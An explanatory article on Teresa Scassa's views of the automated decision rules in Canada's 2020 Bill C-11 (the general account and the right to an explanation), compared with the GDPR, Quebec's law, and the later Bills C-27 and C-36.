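# Teresa Scassa on the automated decision rules in Canada's Bill C-11 of 2020

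## What Bill C-11 proposed for automated decisions in 2020

Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020, was a Canadian federal bill to replace the country's private-sector privacy law. Navdeep Bains, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it on 17 November 2020, but it never became law. Its privacy statute, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have placed two new duties on organizations that use software to make or support judgments about people: to describe that use publicly, and to explain a particular result to the person it concerned if that person asked.

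Teresa Scassa, who assessed Bill C-11 in articles, blog posts and interviews, holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa. Her staff profile there, *Teresa Scassa*, also lists her membership of the Canadian Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, and her blog on current issues in her field.

### The law that the bill would have replaced

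The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) dates from 2000. Scassa recalled in Policy Options that it was hard to win support at the time for legislation on how companies handle personal data. The government introduced it largely to build consumer confidence in online commerce. As a compromise, it added legal rules to an existing voluntary code, the Canadian Standards Association's Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information. The federal privacy commissioner could investigate a complaint and recommend changes, but could not order a company to do anything. A complainant who wanted a binding result had to go on to the Federal Court.

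PIPEDA had no rule specifically for automated decisions. According to *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making* (2021), a post on Barry Sookman's law blog, its general principles probably covered them anyway. Requirements such as consent, accuracy, openness and individual access apply to any use of personal information, whatever the technology, and the commissioner had already applied them to the facial recognition company Clearview AI. But PIPEDA did not expressly require organizations to tell people that an automated system had made a decision about them, or to explain the result.

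In *Bill C-11*, the Library of Parliament's summary for legislators, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020) trace the pressure for reform to the privacy commissioner and the House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics. The commissioner wrote in his 2019–2020 annual report that the law was "simply not up to protecting our rights in a digital environment", and later made separate proposals on artificial intelligence. The committee recommended amendments in its 2018 review of PIPEDA and again after studying the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The government began consultations in June 2018 and in 2019 published a Digital Charter of ten principles, from which the bill took its short title.

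PIPEDA was also due for review in Europe. Under European Union law, companies can send personal data to a country outside the Union without extra guarantees, such as special contract terms, once the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate. The Commission made that finding for PIPEDA in 2001 and reaffirmed it in 2006, both times under an older directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, kept the finding in place for the time being but called for a review every four years. Charland and colleagues took this to mean that PIPEDA would be reassessed by 2022 at the latest, against a higher standard than the one it had met.

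### What counted as an automated decision system

Both new duties depended on section 2 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-11* (2020), which defined an automated decision system as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of ...". Its examples ranged from rules-based systems and regression analysis, which are decades old, to machine learning, deep learning and neural nets.

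Because the definition included the word "assists", it covered a program that produces a score for an employee to consider as well as one that issues the decision itself. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the decision. The drafters took the wording from the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs the government's own systems. The GDPR and Quebec's proposed reform, by contrast, limited their main automated decision rules to decisions made solely by automated means.

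Critics in the legal profession thought the definition was too broad. It had no limit by sector, type of product or seriousness of the outcome. *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making* describes it as "exceptionally broad" and lists film recommendations and targeted advertising among the everyday uses of such technology. Baer, a lawyer who spoke to Canadian Lawyer, thought the definition could cover a digital form on which a consumer answers a few questions and quickly learns whether they are eligible for a mortgage. The text seems to support that reading, since such a form is a rules-based system and replaces a clerk's judgment.

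The scope of the CPPA also limited these rules. Section 6 confined the Act mainly to personal information that organizations handle in commercial activities. It also covered information about employees and job applicants at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines. It did not cover government institutions under the federal Privacy Act, so the rules would not have helped a person whom an immigration department's software had sorted into a slow queue.

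### The general account and the right to an explanation

Section 62(1) required an organization to make information about its privacy policies and practices readily available in plain language, without waiting for a request. Section 62(2) listed what that information had to include. Paragraph (c) was new and required "a general account" of the organization's use of automated decision systems. It applied only to systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions about individuals "could have significant impacts on them". (Scassa's article in Policy Options cites this duty as section 62(1)(c), but it is in section 62(2)(c) of the bill as tabled.)

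Bill C-11 defined neither "general account" nor "significant impacts". A "general account" suggests a description of the practice that is much less detailed than technical documentation, but one sentence might have met the requirement as easily as several pages. For "significant impacts", a regulator looking for a starting point would probably have turned to section 58, on data breaches, which listed types of "significant harm", including financial loss, lost job opportunities and damage to a credit record. However, that list applied only to breaches, and an impact need not be a harm. The word "could" meant that an organization had to judge a system's possible effects in advance, without waiting to see whether anyone suffered.

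The right to an explanation was in section 63, among the older rights of access to one's own data. Under subsection (3), an organization that had used an automated decision system to make a "prediction, recommendation or decision" about someone had to explain, at that person's request, the result and how it had obtained the personal information behind it.

The duty to explain a decision on request had no threshold of significant impact. A person could ask about any prediction, recommendation or decision that a system had made about them, however trivial, and whether or not a human had taken part. A company might therefore have had no obligation to mention a minor system on its website, but still have had to explain that system's output to a customer who learned of it and asked. This makes some sense, since publishing an account of every spam filter would bury the important systems, while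 a company has to explain an output only when someone asks. The weakness is that people seldom ask about systems they have never heard of.

Bains described the right to an explanation slightly differently in the House of Commons of Canada on 24 November 2020. He told members that individuals would have a right to an explanation of a prediction or decision, but he elaborated only on how the data is collected and how it is used. Section 63(3) went further by requiring an explanation of the result as well as the source of the information.

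Section 63(3) did not specify how detailed an explanation had to be. Because the right covered the result, not the system, a general description of how the software works would probably not have been enough. But the organization did not have to name the main factors, give their relative weight, or tell the person what would have changed the outcome. Nothing in the section clearly ruled out an explanation such as "Your score was below our minimum." National Magazine's *Protecting privacy in the era of AI* welcomed the new right but called on the government to give organizations better guidance on what makes an explanation meaningful. The bill allowed for this. It gave cabinet a general power to make regulations, and section 109 required the commissioner to develop guidance for organizations, though neither provision mentioned automated decisions.

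A request had to be in writing, and the organization had to assist anyone who needed help preparing one. It then had 30 days to answer, and could extend this by up to 30 more if it sent notice and reasons. Failing to answer by the deadline counted as a refusal. Any fee had to be minimal, and the organization had to tell the person about it beforehand. Section 66 required the answer to be in plain language, so a company could not meet its duty by sending a page of model coefficients.

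### An invented example: a refused loan

Suppose an online lender uses a model to score personal loan applications out of 1,000, based on income, existing debts, payment history and time at the current address. The lender requires a score of at least 620. An applicant scores 580, an employee glances at the score and agrees with it, and the lender emails the applicant a refusal. The bill's rules on automated decisions would apply despite the employee's involvement, because the model assisted a human judgment.

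Before applying, she could have read on the lender's website that it uses an automated system to assess loan applications. A loan refusal is a very clear case of a possible significant impact, so the general account would have had to cover the model. On the same page, she would have found what types of personal information the lender holds, how to request access and whom to contact. The lender would not have had to disclose the minimum score there.

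After the refusal, she can write to the lender and ask for an explanation. The lender has 30 days, unless the deadline is extended, to explain the refusal in plain language and tell her how it obtained the information it used, for instance that her income came from the application form and her payment history from a credit bureau. At the same time, she can use the ordinary right of access to see the information the lender holds about her and learn which third parties, or types of third party, it has disclosed it to. Her score is information about an identifiable individual, so she has a good argument for seeing that too.

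If the explanation for a lender's refusal revealed a missed payment that belonged to somebody else, the applicant could show under section 71 that her record was wrong. The lender would then have to correct it and, where appropriate, pass the correction on to others with access to it. But the bill did not require the lender to run the model again with the right data, put her case before a human reviewer or reconsider the refusal. These sections also gave her no right to opt out of the scoring model. If the data were accurate but she thought the result unfair, she was entitled only to the explanation under the automated decision rules.

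She also could not have demanded the model itself. Section 63 gave her access to information about herself, which does not include the weights that the lender applies to everyone. Section 70(7)(b) added that an organization need not "give access to personal information" where doing so would reveal confidential commercial information. If the confidential part could be separated from the rest, the organization had to remove it and provide the remainder. It is unclear whether a lender could have used this exception to give a less detailed explanation, because the exception covers access to personal information, and an explanation is arguably something else.

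The general account was narrower in scope than the explanations an individual could request. If the lender also ran a program to predict which customers would respond to a new credit card offer, it might reasonably conclude that this prediction had no significant impact on anybody and leave it out of the general account. The applicant could still have asked for an explanation of the prediction about her.

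### Enforcement and the end of the bill

If the lender ignored her request, she could complain to the privacy commissioner. After an investigation and a formal inquiry, the commissioner could order an organization to comply with the CPPA, a power the commissioner lacked under PIPEDA. The inquiry had to end within a year of the complaint, or two with an extension. Either side could then appeal to a new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, and an order that still stood could become enforceable as an order of the Federal Court.

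The tribunal could have imposed penalties on the commissioner's recommendation, up to the higher of 10 million Canadian dollars and 3% of gross global revenue, but not for breaches of the automated decision rules. Section 93(1) in the House of Commons of Canada text lists the provisions whose breach could lead to a penalty, including those on excessive collection, consent obtained by deception, disposal of data and security safeguards. The list omits sections 62 and 63, which contain the automated decision rules. A company that published no general account, or refused every request for an explanation, could have been ordered to comply.

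Fines and damages were available only at a later stage. An organization that knowingly disobeyed the commissioner's order committed an offence under section 125, punishable by a fine of up to 25 million dollars or 5% of gross global revenue, whichever was higher. An individual could also sue for damages once a finding of contravention was final, but only for loss or injury that the contravention had caused. The refused applicant would have had difficulty proving this, because her loss came from the refusal and the lender's breach was its failure to explain it.

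None of these proposals came into force. The House of Commons debated the bill at second reading on three days, the last of them 19 April 2021, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill's progress, *C-11, 43rd Parliament, 2nd session*. No committee studied it. The Canadian Bar Association's *Digital Charter Implementation Act* notes that the bill died on the Order Paper, the list of Parliament's pending business, when the 2021 election was called. The association's privacy section still sent in its comments afterwards, expecting another bill.

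## What Scassa welcomed and what she found wanting, 2020–2021

Scassa supported Bill C-11 as a reform, and her recorded comments on its automated decision rules are favourable. She criticized other parts of the bill, above all the rules on when a company could collect and use personal information without telling anyone. Several of those rules would have determined what data a company could use to build or run an automated system.

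### Her reactions in November 2020

Around the time of the tabling, a reporter interviewed Scassa for the IT World Canada article *New Canadian privacy regime steps in the right direction*. According to the article, she liked the right to challenge firms on how they use artificial intelligence and automated decision software. "Challenge" is the reporter's paraphrase and could mislead, because the bill gave nobody a right to have a decision reconsidered. The article's next sentence describes a narrower right, roughly the one in section 63(3), for affected people to ask how a system reached a decision and what data it used. The interview therefore shows that Scassa welcomed the right to an explanation, but not that she read a right to contest decisions into the bill.

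In her own article in Policy Options, Scassa wrote that the growing use of AI in profiling, facial recognition and automated decision-making raised questions about people's rights to know how companies use their information, to understand how that use affects them, and to have recourse against abuse. She listed the general account and the right to an explanation first among the new provisions meant to address such challenges, and ended by calling the bill a "major and credible attempt" at reform. She gave each of the two rules one sentence and did not assess whether it would work. The general account helps people know how their information is used and the explanation helps them understand the effects, but neither offers much recourse, a conclusion she did not draw in the article.

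Scassa was more critical of enforcement. In National Magazine's *Privacy and the means for enforcement*, she said the bill was an improvement, "but PIPEDA set a really low bar". Only one member of the new tribunal had to be an expert in privacy law, so its quality would depend on the government that appointed it. People could sue only after a successful complaint to the commissioner and any appeal to the tribunal, which might take years. If the commissioner declined to take a complaint, they could not sue at all. She added that a government could weaken even the best law by underfunding the commissioner's office. She was speaking about the whole bill, but anyone whose request for an explanation was ignored by a company would have to go through the same process.

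### The consent exception and its effect on explanations

Bill C-11 kept consent as the general rule and added exceptions for certain "business activities". Scassa found some of these straightforward, such as using the information needed to deliver a product the customer had asked for. But in Policy Options she called the potential scope of section 18(2)(e) "unsettling". It covered activities for which obtaining consent would be impracticable because the organization had no direct relationship with the individual. She noted that the exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and that the organization could not use the information to influence the individual.

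Suppose a firm collects shoppers' transaction records from many retailers and trains a model on them to flag likely fraud. It has never dealt with the shoppers, and asking each of them for consent would be hard. The ban on influencing people would apply more easily to an advertiser than to this firm, which only wants to classify shoppers. If the exception applied, the firm could collect the records without the shoppers' knowledge.

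A shopper whom the model flagged would still have had a right to an explanation, since section 63(3) did not depend on consent. But she would have had to know that the firm existed before she could write to it. The firm might have had to publish a general account, but on a website that she had no reason to visit. Scassa told National Magazine that the section 18 exceptions were "hugely problematic". If people do not know what an organization is doing with their information, she asked, "how can you tell if it's gone off the rails?" She was not talking about automated decisions in particular, but her objection is especially serious for a right that people can use only by asking.

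In the book chapter *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Data Protection in Canada*, Scassa wrote that mechanisms based on individual consent no longer seemed adequate for big data analytics, AI and machine learning. She told Canadian Lawyer in 2022 that people often can't negotiate data collection, for instance when they open a bank account. She objected to section 18 because it removed people's knowledge as well as their consent.

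The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2021), then led by Daniel Therrien, went further in its May 2021 submission on the bill. It called for the repeal of section 18(2)(e) because it found no reasonable justification for an exception based on impracticability, though it accepted that some services, such as search engines, might need a specific exception.

### De-identified and publicly available data

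The bill would also have let companies de-identify personal information without the individual's knowledge or consent and then use it for internal research and development, which could include training a model. Scassa, again in Policy Options, questioned whether the provision could work as written. She did not see how data could meet the definition of de-identified information if the company also kept the same data in identifiable form.

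For example, a lender might remove names and addresses from 50,000 old loan files and use the rest to develop a scoring model. Each row would still have a loan amount, a date and a payment record, and the lender's original files would contain the same figures next to the borrowers' names. Anyone with access to both could match many of the rows to borrowers. On a strict reading, the data would not count as de-identified, and the lender would need consent or another exception. On a loose reading, the lender could train the model without telling the borrowers. The right to an explanation would not have helped past borrowers whose files were used to train the model but whom it never scored, because they would have had no score to ask about.

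Her third doubt concerned cabinet's power to widen the exceptions to consent by regulation. Under Bill C-11, as under PIPEDA, regulations would define the "publicly available" information that organizations can use without consent. Scassa wrote that many organizations wanted to harvest social media on that basis. The regulations of the time did not allow it, but cabinet could change them fairly easily and with less public debate than a statute requires. Cabinet could also have added to the list of business activities exempt from consent.

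The investigation of Clearview AI, which had collected images of people from the internet for its facial recognition service, illustrates Scassa's concern. As the law firm BLG (2021) reported, Canadian regulators affirmed that public social media profiles do not fall under the "publicly available" exception, so Clearview should have obtained consent. The regulators could have stopped there, but they also examined at length whether the company's purposes were appropriate. BLG thought they probably wanted the decision to survive the passage of Bill C-11. Scassa's concern was well founded, because cabinet could have removed the consent problem for the next such company by widening the exception through regulation. However, the separate requirement of an appropriate purpose would still have applied.

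### Data sent abroad, and her statements of 2021

Scassa's strongest criticism in the IT World Canada interview concerned data that companies send to other countries for processing. She was "very troubled" that the bill did not set clear safeguards for these transfers, as the GDPR does. Section 11 required an organization to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that a service provider gave substantially the same protection as the Act, but did not mention providers outside Canada.

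She developed the point in *Bill C-11's Treatment of Cross-Border Transfers of Personal Information* (2021), a paper for the privacy commissioner, who endorsed its 12 recommendations. The paper does not discuss the automated decision rules, but it covers companies that collect data abroad and could supply automated decision systems.

One problem was data that a provider collects for itself, such as recordings of customers' voices that an offshore call centre makes for its own audits. Section 11(2) made a provider directly accountable when it used information for purposes other than those "for which the information was transferred", but nobody had transferred these recordings to the call centre. Scassa thought the provision might therefore not cover them, so the individual would have to show that the provider had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada before the Canadian law would apply.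 Such a provider might also rely on section 18(2)(e) to avoid the notice and consent requirements. She recommended closing that exception to offshore providers that collect and use data on their own behalf, a narrower remedy than the repeal the commissioner wanted.

Data brokers and facial recognition companies often collect information before any Canadian client hires them. Scassa thought the bill appeared to make the client responsible for how the provider had gathered the data, even if the provider had obeyed its own country's law. She wanted the Act to state this expressly. A Canadian company would then have had to check the origin of a foreign face database before using it.

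She also found the public notice of foreign transfers too weak. Section 62(2)(d), next to the general account requirement, made organizations state "whether or not" they carried out transfers with reasonably foreseeable privacy implications. Scassa could not tell whether a company with no such transfers had to say so. She wanted companies to name the countries involved and warn of any risk that foreign authorities could obtain the data. Under the bill as tabled, a bank using a foreign scoring service could have described the scoring in general terms and mentioned a foreign transfer without telling customers where their data went.

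By September 2021 the bill had died. In the Empire Club of Canada's panel discussion *How Canada's Changing Privacy Landscape Will Impact Business, Consumers, and You* (2021), Scassa said it had tried to do "an awful lot of things at once": protect individuals, give businesses more room to use data, and strengthen enforcement. She said businesses wanted personal data to build AI applications as well as to manage their customers, which put pressure on lawmakers to serve both aims in one statute. She found some parts of the bill very interesting and others problematic, but did not name the automated decision rules in either group. Another panellist, the lawyer Éloïse Gratton, praised the right to be informed of automated decision-making. Scassa hoped to see a modified version of the bill reach committee.

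She did not say in any of these statements what was missing from the automated decision rules themselves. These statements do not include her blog posts on the bill, where she may have said more.

### What other critics wanted added

Others did criticize the rules directly. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had spent years comparing what companies say about personal data with what they do. It studied WeChat, a Chinese social media service whose operator had monitored the messages of users who signed up in Canada to develop the censorship index it applied to accounts registered in China. The researchers found no clear warning of this in the company's public documents.

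Because of that experience, Citizen Lab's *Canada's Proposed Privacy Law Reforms Are Not Enough* (2021) recommended replacing "a general account" of automated decision systems with "a specific account". It also recommended that companies be equally specific about the types of data they hold and how they use them. The WeChat case suggests that the change on data use might have mattered more, because the censorship system did not necessarily make any decision about the users in Canada whose messages fed it. Even a specific account of automated decisions about individuals might therefore have left those users out.

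Citizen Lab also criticized the bill for not letting people object to the use of an automated system, and for not requiring an employee to take part in assessing decisions with legal consequences. It is right on both points. *Bill C-11 Explained* (Kenyon 2021), an interview with lead author Christopher Parsons, repeats the criticism and proposes an opt-out.

Phillips and Scott, writing in National Magazine, objected that the bill did not define what an explanation must contain and treated all automated decisions alike. The second objection holds for explanations but not for the general account, which the bill required only for decisions with a significant impact.

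Four days before Bill C-11 was tabled, The Wire Report's *OPC seeks right for Canadians to push back on AI decision making* (13 November 2020) reported that the privacy commissioner's office had recommended a right to contest automated decisions. The bill included a right to an explanation, which the commissioner had also proposed, but not a right to contest decisions.

In May 2021 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada argued that companies should also have to log and trace the personal information used in automated decisions, so that those decisions could be explained and contested. The commissioner, Therrien, told a parliamentary committee that the bill contained no such requirement, in a statement published on openparliament.ca. Without records, a company asked in June about a refusal in March might be unable to explain it because it had since retrained the model and changed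 the applicant's file. The office also wanted the power to inspect companies without first having grounds to suspect a violation, partly to check automated systems, which would have helped people who did not know enough to complain.

### How the GDPR and Quebec's law compare

The critics could point to existing models, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

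Quebec's legislature adopted Bill 64 in September 2021. The bill's automated decision rule is now section 12.1 of the province's private-sector privacy act. The rule applies however minor a decision's effects are but, like Article 22, covers only decisions that no human takes part in.

| | Bill C-11 | GDPR | Quebec, section 12.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results covered | Predictions, recommendations and decisions, even with human involvement | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Exclusively automated decisions |
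| Notice without a request | General public account, if impacts could be significant | Notice to the individual, with meaningful information about the logic involved | Notice to the individual, at the latest with the decision |
| On request | Explanation of the result and of how the organization obtained the data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Data used, reasons, and principal factors and parameters |
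| Human review | None | Yes, in contract and consent cases | Chance to present observations to an employee who can review the decision |

Bill C-11 covered more decisions than Quebec's rule or the GDPR but gave people fewer ways to respond to them. It would have covered the refused loan applicant from the earlier example even though an employee had glanced at the score. Under the other two, she might first have had to argue that this glance was not real human involvement. If she succeeded, Quebec's rule would have given her the main factors behind the refusal and someone to put her case to. Under the GDPR, a lender relying on the contract exception could have used the model without her consent but would have had to let her contest the result.

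Scassa did compare Bill C-11 with the GDPR and Bill 64 in her May 2021 paper, but only on transfers of data abroad.

### Whether companies could comply, and whether privacy law was the right tool

Sookman and two other lawyers, Adam Goldenberg and Charles Morgan, analysed the bill in *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making*, published on Sookman's blog in 2021, as he later recalled in *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making* (Sookman, 2022). They accepted that the Canadian and Quebec proposals might help to ensure that AI uses personal information responsibly. But they asked what the duties would require in practice, whether organizations could meet them, whether they went too far or not far enough, and whether privacy law was the right instrument at all.

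The text supports them on compliance in one respect. Because the definition was so broad and the bill set no threshold for explanations, a large retailer would have needed to be ready to explain thousands of minor outputs, some from models its own staff could not easily explain. But the bill required little of each explanation. Wendy Mee, a privacy lawyer at Blakes, told Canadian Lawyer that the requirements were "not overly onerous" and mainly concerned transparency. Her view fits the text better, at least for a company that keeps track of its systems. The vague standard was also a problem for companies, which could not be sure that a short answer was enough until the commissioner or the tribunal had ruled on one.

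A threshold for explanations like the one for the general account would have eased the burden without weakening protection for the decisions that matter most. Quebec limits the burden differently, by excluding decisions in which a human takes part, but the same exclusion in Bill C-11 would have left out many scores that employees routinely follow.

Bill C-11 regulated automated systems only where they involved personal information in activities that the Act covered, and it relied mainly on individuals to exercise their rights. Suppose a lender's model uses accurate data but refuses applicants from one neighbourhood far more often than others. Each applicant could obtain an explanation of her own refusal, but those explanations might not reveal the pattern. Someone would have to test the model across all applicants to find it, and the automated decision rules did not require such testing.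 A right to contest would help an applicant whose own case the model had misjudged, but it would not oblige the lender to examine the model. Canada would have needed to impose duties on those who build and use such systems, either in the privacy statute or in a separate law.

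## How the rules changed in Bills C-27 and C-36

The Canadian government tried twice more to replace PIPEDA. In June 2022 it tabled Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, with a revised CPPA and a separate statute on AI systems. That bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. On 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, tabled Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA). The new Act would codify PIPEDA's principles and still rest on consent, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Bill C-36* (2026).

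### The automated decision clauses compared

Bill C-27 barely changed the general account but rewrote the right to an explanation. Section 63(3) now limited that right to predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a significant impact on the person asking. A new section 63(4) required the explanation to give the type of personal information used, its source, and the reasons or principal factors that led to the result.

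The threshold narrowed the right to an explanation by excluding trivial outputs. It also gave companies a new ground for refusing requests, because they would be the first to judge whether an impact was significant. Sometimes a person needs the explanation to know how significant the impact is. For example, a shopper whose orders keep arriving late may not know that a fraud model has flagged her, or what else the flag affects.

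Bill C-27 listed what an explanation had to include, which strengthened the right for everyone who still had it. The answer "Your score was below our minimum" would not have been enough on its own, at least because it left out the type and source of the information used. The phrase "reasons or principal factors" still left some room for an answer with little detail, because a lender could argue that the low score was the reason.

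Bill C-36 keeps the list and changes the threshold again. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, people could ask for an explanation only if the result could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on them, which the firm considers a higher threshold. The same threshold applies to the duty to disclose the use of automated systems, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation*. The bill also adds a right to make written representations to an employee who can review the decision.

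| | Bill C-11 (2020) | Bill C-27 (2022) | Bill C-36 (2026), per Gowling WLG and Canadian HR Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision system | Technology that assists or replaces human judgment | Same in substance | Same in substance |
| General account | If results could have significant impacts | Same in substance | Disclosure of use, if results could have a legal or similarly significant effect |
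| Who may ask for an explanation | Anyone the result is about | Only if the result could have a significant impact on the person | Only if it could have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person |
| What it must contain | The result, and how the organization obtained the data | Type of data, its source, and reasons or principal factors | Type of data, its source and principal factors |
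| Right to object, contest or obtain human review | None | None | Written representations to an employee able to review the decision |

The new threshold would matter most for moderately important results. If a model raised a customer's insurance premium by 200 dollars a year, for example, she could plausibly call that a significant impact, but she would find it harder to show that it resembles a change in her legal position.

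Either bill would cover the loan applicant who was refused with a score of 580. Under Bill C-27, the lender would have had to tell her, for instance, that the main factors were her existing debts and her short time at her address, but it could probably have declined to explain its prediction about whether she would want a credit card. Under Bill C-36, she could also write to an employee who can review the refusal, to point out that the missed payment on her file was somebody else's.

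Gowling WLG describes a right to put her case to somebody with the power to review the refusal, but not a right to have it reconsidered, so she would not necessarily get a new decision. The clause would still go further than Quebec's in one respect. Quebec offers this chance only when no human took part in the decision, whereas the definition in Bill C-36 includes systems that merely assist an employee.

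When the industry committee studied Bill C-27, Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member, told the witnesses Levac and Plourde that, unlike Quebec's law, the bill did not let anyone oppose the use of an automated system or have its decision reviewed. In the exchange, recorded on openparliament.ca, he asked them what this could mean for consumers. Lemire was right about review, but Quebec's section 12.1 does not let people refuse the system either. Citizen Lab had identified both gaps in Bill C-11. Bill C-36 partly fills the gap on review, but Gowling WLG's summary of the bill mentions no right to object.

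Sookman thought in December 2022 that Bill C-27 tried to fix some of Bill C-11's faults but left many in place and added new ones. The automated decision clauses support the first two points. He and his co-authors had asked in *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making* what the duties would require in practice, and the new list of what an explanation had to include gave companies part of an answer. The significant impact threshold also reduced the number of outputs they had to be ready to explain. But the bill still did not define a significant impact, and its definition of an automated decision system was as broad as before.

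### Scassa's testimony on Bill C-27

On 26 October 2023, Scassa told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that she had concerns about both the CPPA and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the bill's new statute on AI systems (*Evidence*, 2023). Her five-minute opening statement was about the CPPA but did not mention its automated decision rules. This omission is weak evidence that the rules satisfied her, since she referred members to her own writings and to a report by the Centre for Digital Rights for many of her concerns. She generally supported the amendments that Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had recommended that April.

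Scassa returned to several of her objections to Bill C-11. Bill C-27 dropped section 18(2)(e), the consent exception for companies with no direct relationship to the individual, and added one for activities in which a company has a "legitimate interest". Scassa listed the new exception's limits for the committee: the interest had to outweigh any adverse effects on the individual, a reasonable person had to expect the activity, and the company could not use the information to influence anyone's behaviour or decisions.

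This partly addressed Scassa's objection. The fraud-detection firm in the earlier example would have had to weigh the shoppers' interests and document its reasoning before collecting their transaction records. It still would not have had to tell them, so they would not have known to ask for an explanation. Scassa's criticism may not have prompted the change, since the privacy commissioner's office had called for the repeal of section 18(2)(e) in 2021.

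She now worried that the bill also kept implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances. A company could rely on implied consent to avoid the guardrails, so she wanted Parliament to remove it altogether. Michael Geist, who also teaches law at the University of Ottawa, told the same hearing that the bill called this practice "not appropriate" but set no penalty for it. Companies would therefore have had little reason to comply.

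Bill C-36 does not adopt Scassa's solution. It keeps implied consent as an exception to express consent, as Geist (2026) noted after the bill was tabled. According to Gowling WLG, the bill also extends the legitimate interest exception to the disclosure of data and requires companies to document a privacy impact assessment before they rely on that exception.

In 2020, Scassa was unsure whether data could count as de-identified while the company kept the originals. Bill C-27 settled the question by lowering the standard. Data now qualified if nobody could identify the individual directly, even if some risk of identification remained. Brenda McPhail, a privacy researcher at McMaster University, told the committee that this weakened the earlier definition, because a postal code, a gender and a few other details can together identify one person. Under C-27, a lender could have removed the names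 and addresses from its 50,000 old loan files and trained a scoring model on the rest, without wondering whether the files qualified. Bill C-36 has a similar definition.

Scassa was concerned about how the new meaning of "de-identified" affected section 39, which let companies disclose de-identified data to a potentially very broad range of bodies for "socially beneficial purposes" without people's knowledge or consent. The drafters had copied the section word for word from Bill C-11, where "de-identified" meant what she said people now understand as anonymized. Under the new meaning, the same wording would have let companies share data that others could more easily trace back to individuals. She wanted companies to notify the privacy commissioner in writing and sign a data-sharing agreement, and ideally to notify the public as well.

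Bill C-27 did not address Scassa's objection about publicly available information. Section 51 again let cabinet decide by regulation which public information companies could use without consent. Scassa reminded the committee of Clearview AI's database of scraped photographs. New regulations or the tribunal that the bill would have created could reverse the commissioner's position that the exception does not cover social media. She asked for a clear rule in the Act itself against harvesting personal data from the internet, with limited exceptions, and offered to draft wording, which the chair asked her to send.

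The bill did little about transfers of data abroad, the subject of her strongest criticism in 2020. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, told the committee that he knew of no other modern privacy law that lacked proper guidance for businesses on processing data offshore. He recommended copying Quebec's requirement that companies assess the risks before transferring data, including the legal framework at the destination.

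Section 57 of Bill C-36 contains such a rule. It would require a company to carry out a privacy impact assessment before sending personal information outside Canada, and then to reduce the risks it finds, for example by contract. This meets much of Scassa's 2020 objection. It does less to meet her later request that companies name the countries involved, because it gives the regulator, not the customer, access to the assessment. A bank could comply with section 57 without telling an applicant which country her data went to for scoring.

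The later bills addressed only some of her complaints about enforcement. She had objected that only one member of the tribunal in Bill C-11 needed expertise in privacy law. Bill C-27 raised the number to three, and Bill C-36 has no tribunal. All three bills, however, let people sue for damages only after a finding that the company broke the law, a delay she had criticized in 2020.

Scassa ended her 2023 statement by calling it unacceptable that the CPPA did not apply to political parties. If a party's software had scored a voter as a likely supporter, the voter would have had no right under the Act to ask why.

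### AIDA and what individual explanations could not show

AIDA might have helped to expose a lending model that refuses applicants from one neighbourhood far more often than those from others, a pattern that individual explanations might not reveal. It would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output, and to monitor their compliance with those measures. If the lender's model counted as high-impact, the lender would have had to look for bias even if no one complained.

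In *Regulating AI in Canada*, an article for the Canadian Bar Review, Scassa (2023) nevertheless recommended that the government scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation, because it had introduced the act without any public discussion. She also objected to how much AIDA left to regulations. Cabinet would have decided what "high-impact" meant, so a reader of the bill could not tell whether it covered a loan-scoring model.

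AIDA required companies to publish descriptions of their systems, which could have supplemented the CPPA's general account. But here too, the minister's regulations would have set when and how companies published these descriptions, and could have specified their contents. Until those regulations existed, nobody could say whether a description would help an applicant understand a refusal.

The preamble to Bill C-27 called for an "agile" regulatory framework, meaning one that could keep up with a changing technology. Scassa argued that agility comes from regulators who can respond flexibly and use good data, not from rules that ministers can change more easily than a statute. AIDA created no independent regulator and gave oversight to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, who was also responsible for supporting the growth of the AI industry.

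Under this arrangement, the duties that Scassa describes would have been owed under the minister's supervision, not to individuals who asked. A refused applicant could have used the CPPA to learn about her own case, but would have depended on the minister to act on a pattern of biased refusals. Scassa's objections to AIDA were therefore about who would write and enforce the rules, and they do not imply that she thought individual explanations were enough.

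AIDA lapsed with the rest of Bill C-27, and Bill C-36 has no equivalent, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) explains that the government had indicated in its national AI strategy that it would address the risks of AI through targeted legislation. Parliament may yet regulate AI systems in another bill, since Geist (2026) included AI regulation among the digital policy bills under debate in October 2026. Under Bill C-36 the regulator could audit a lender's compliance, but none of the automated decision duties that Gowling WLG lists would require the lender to test its model for bias.

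### The new regulator and the progress of Bill C-36

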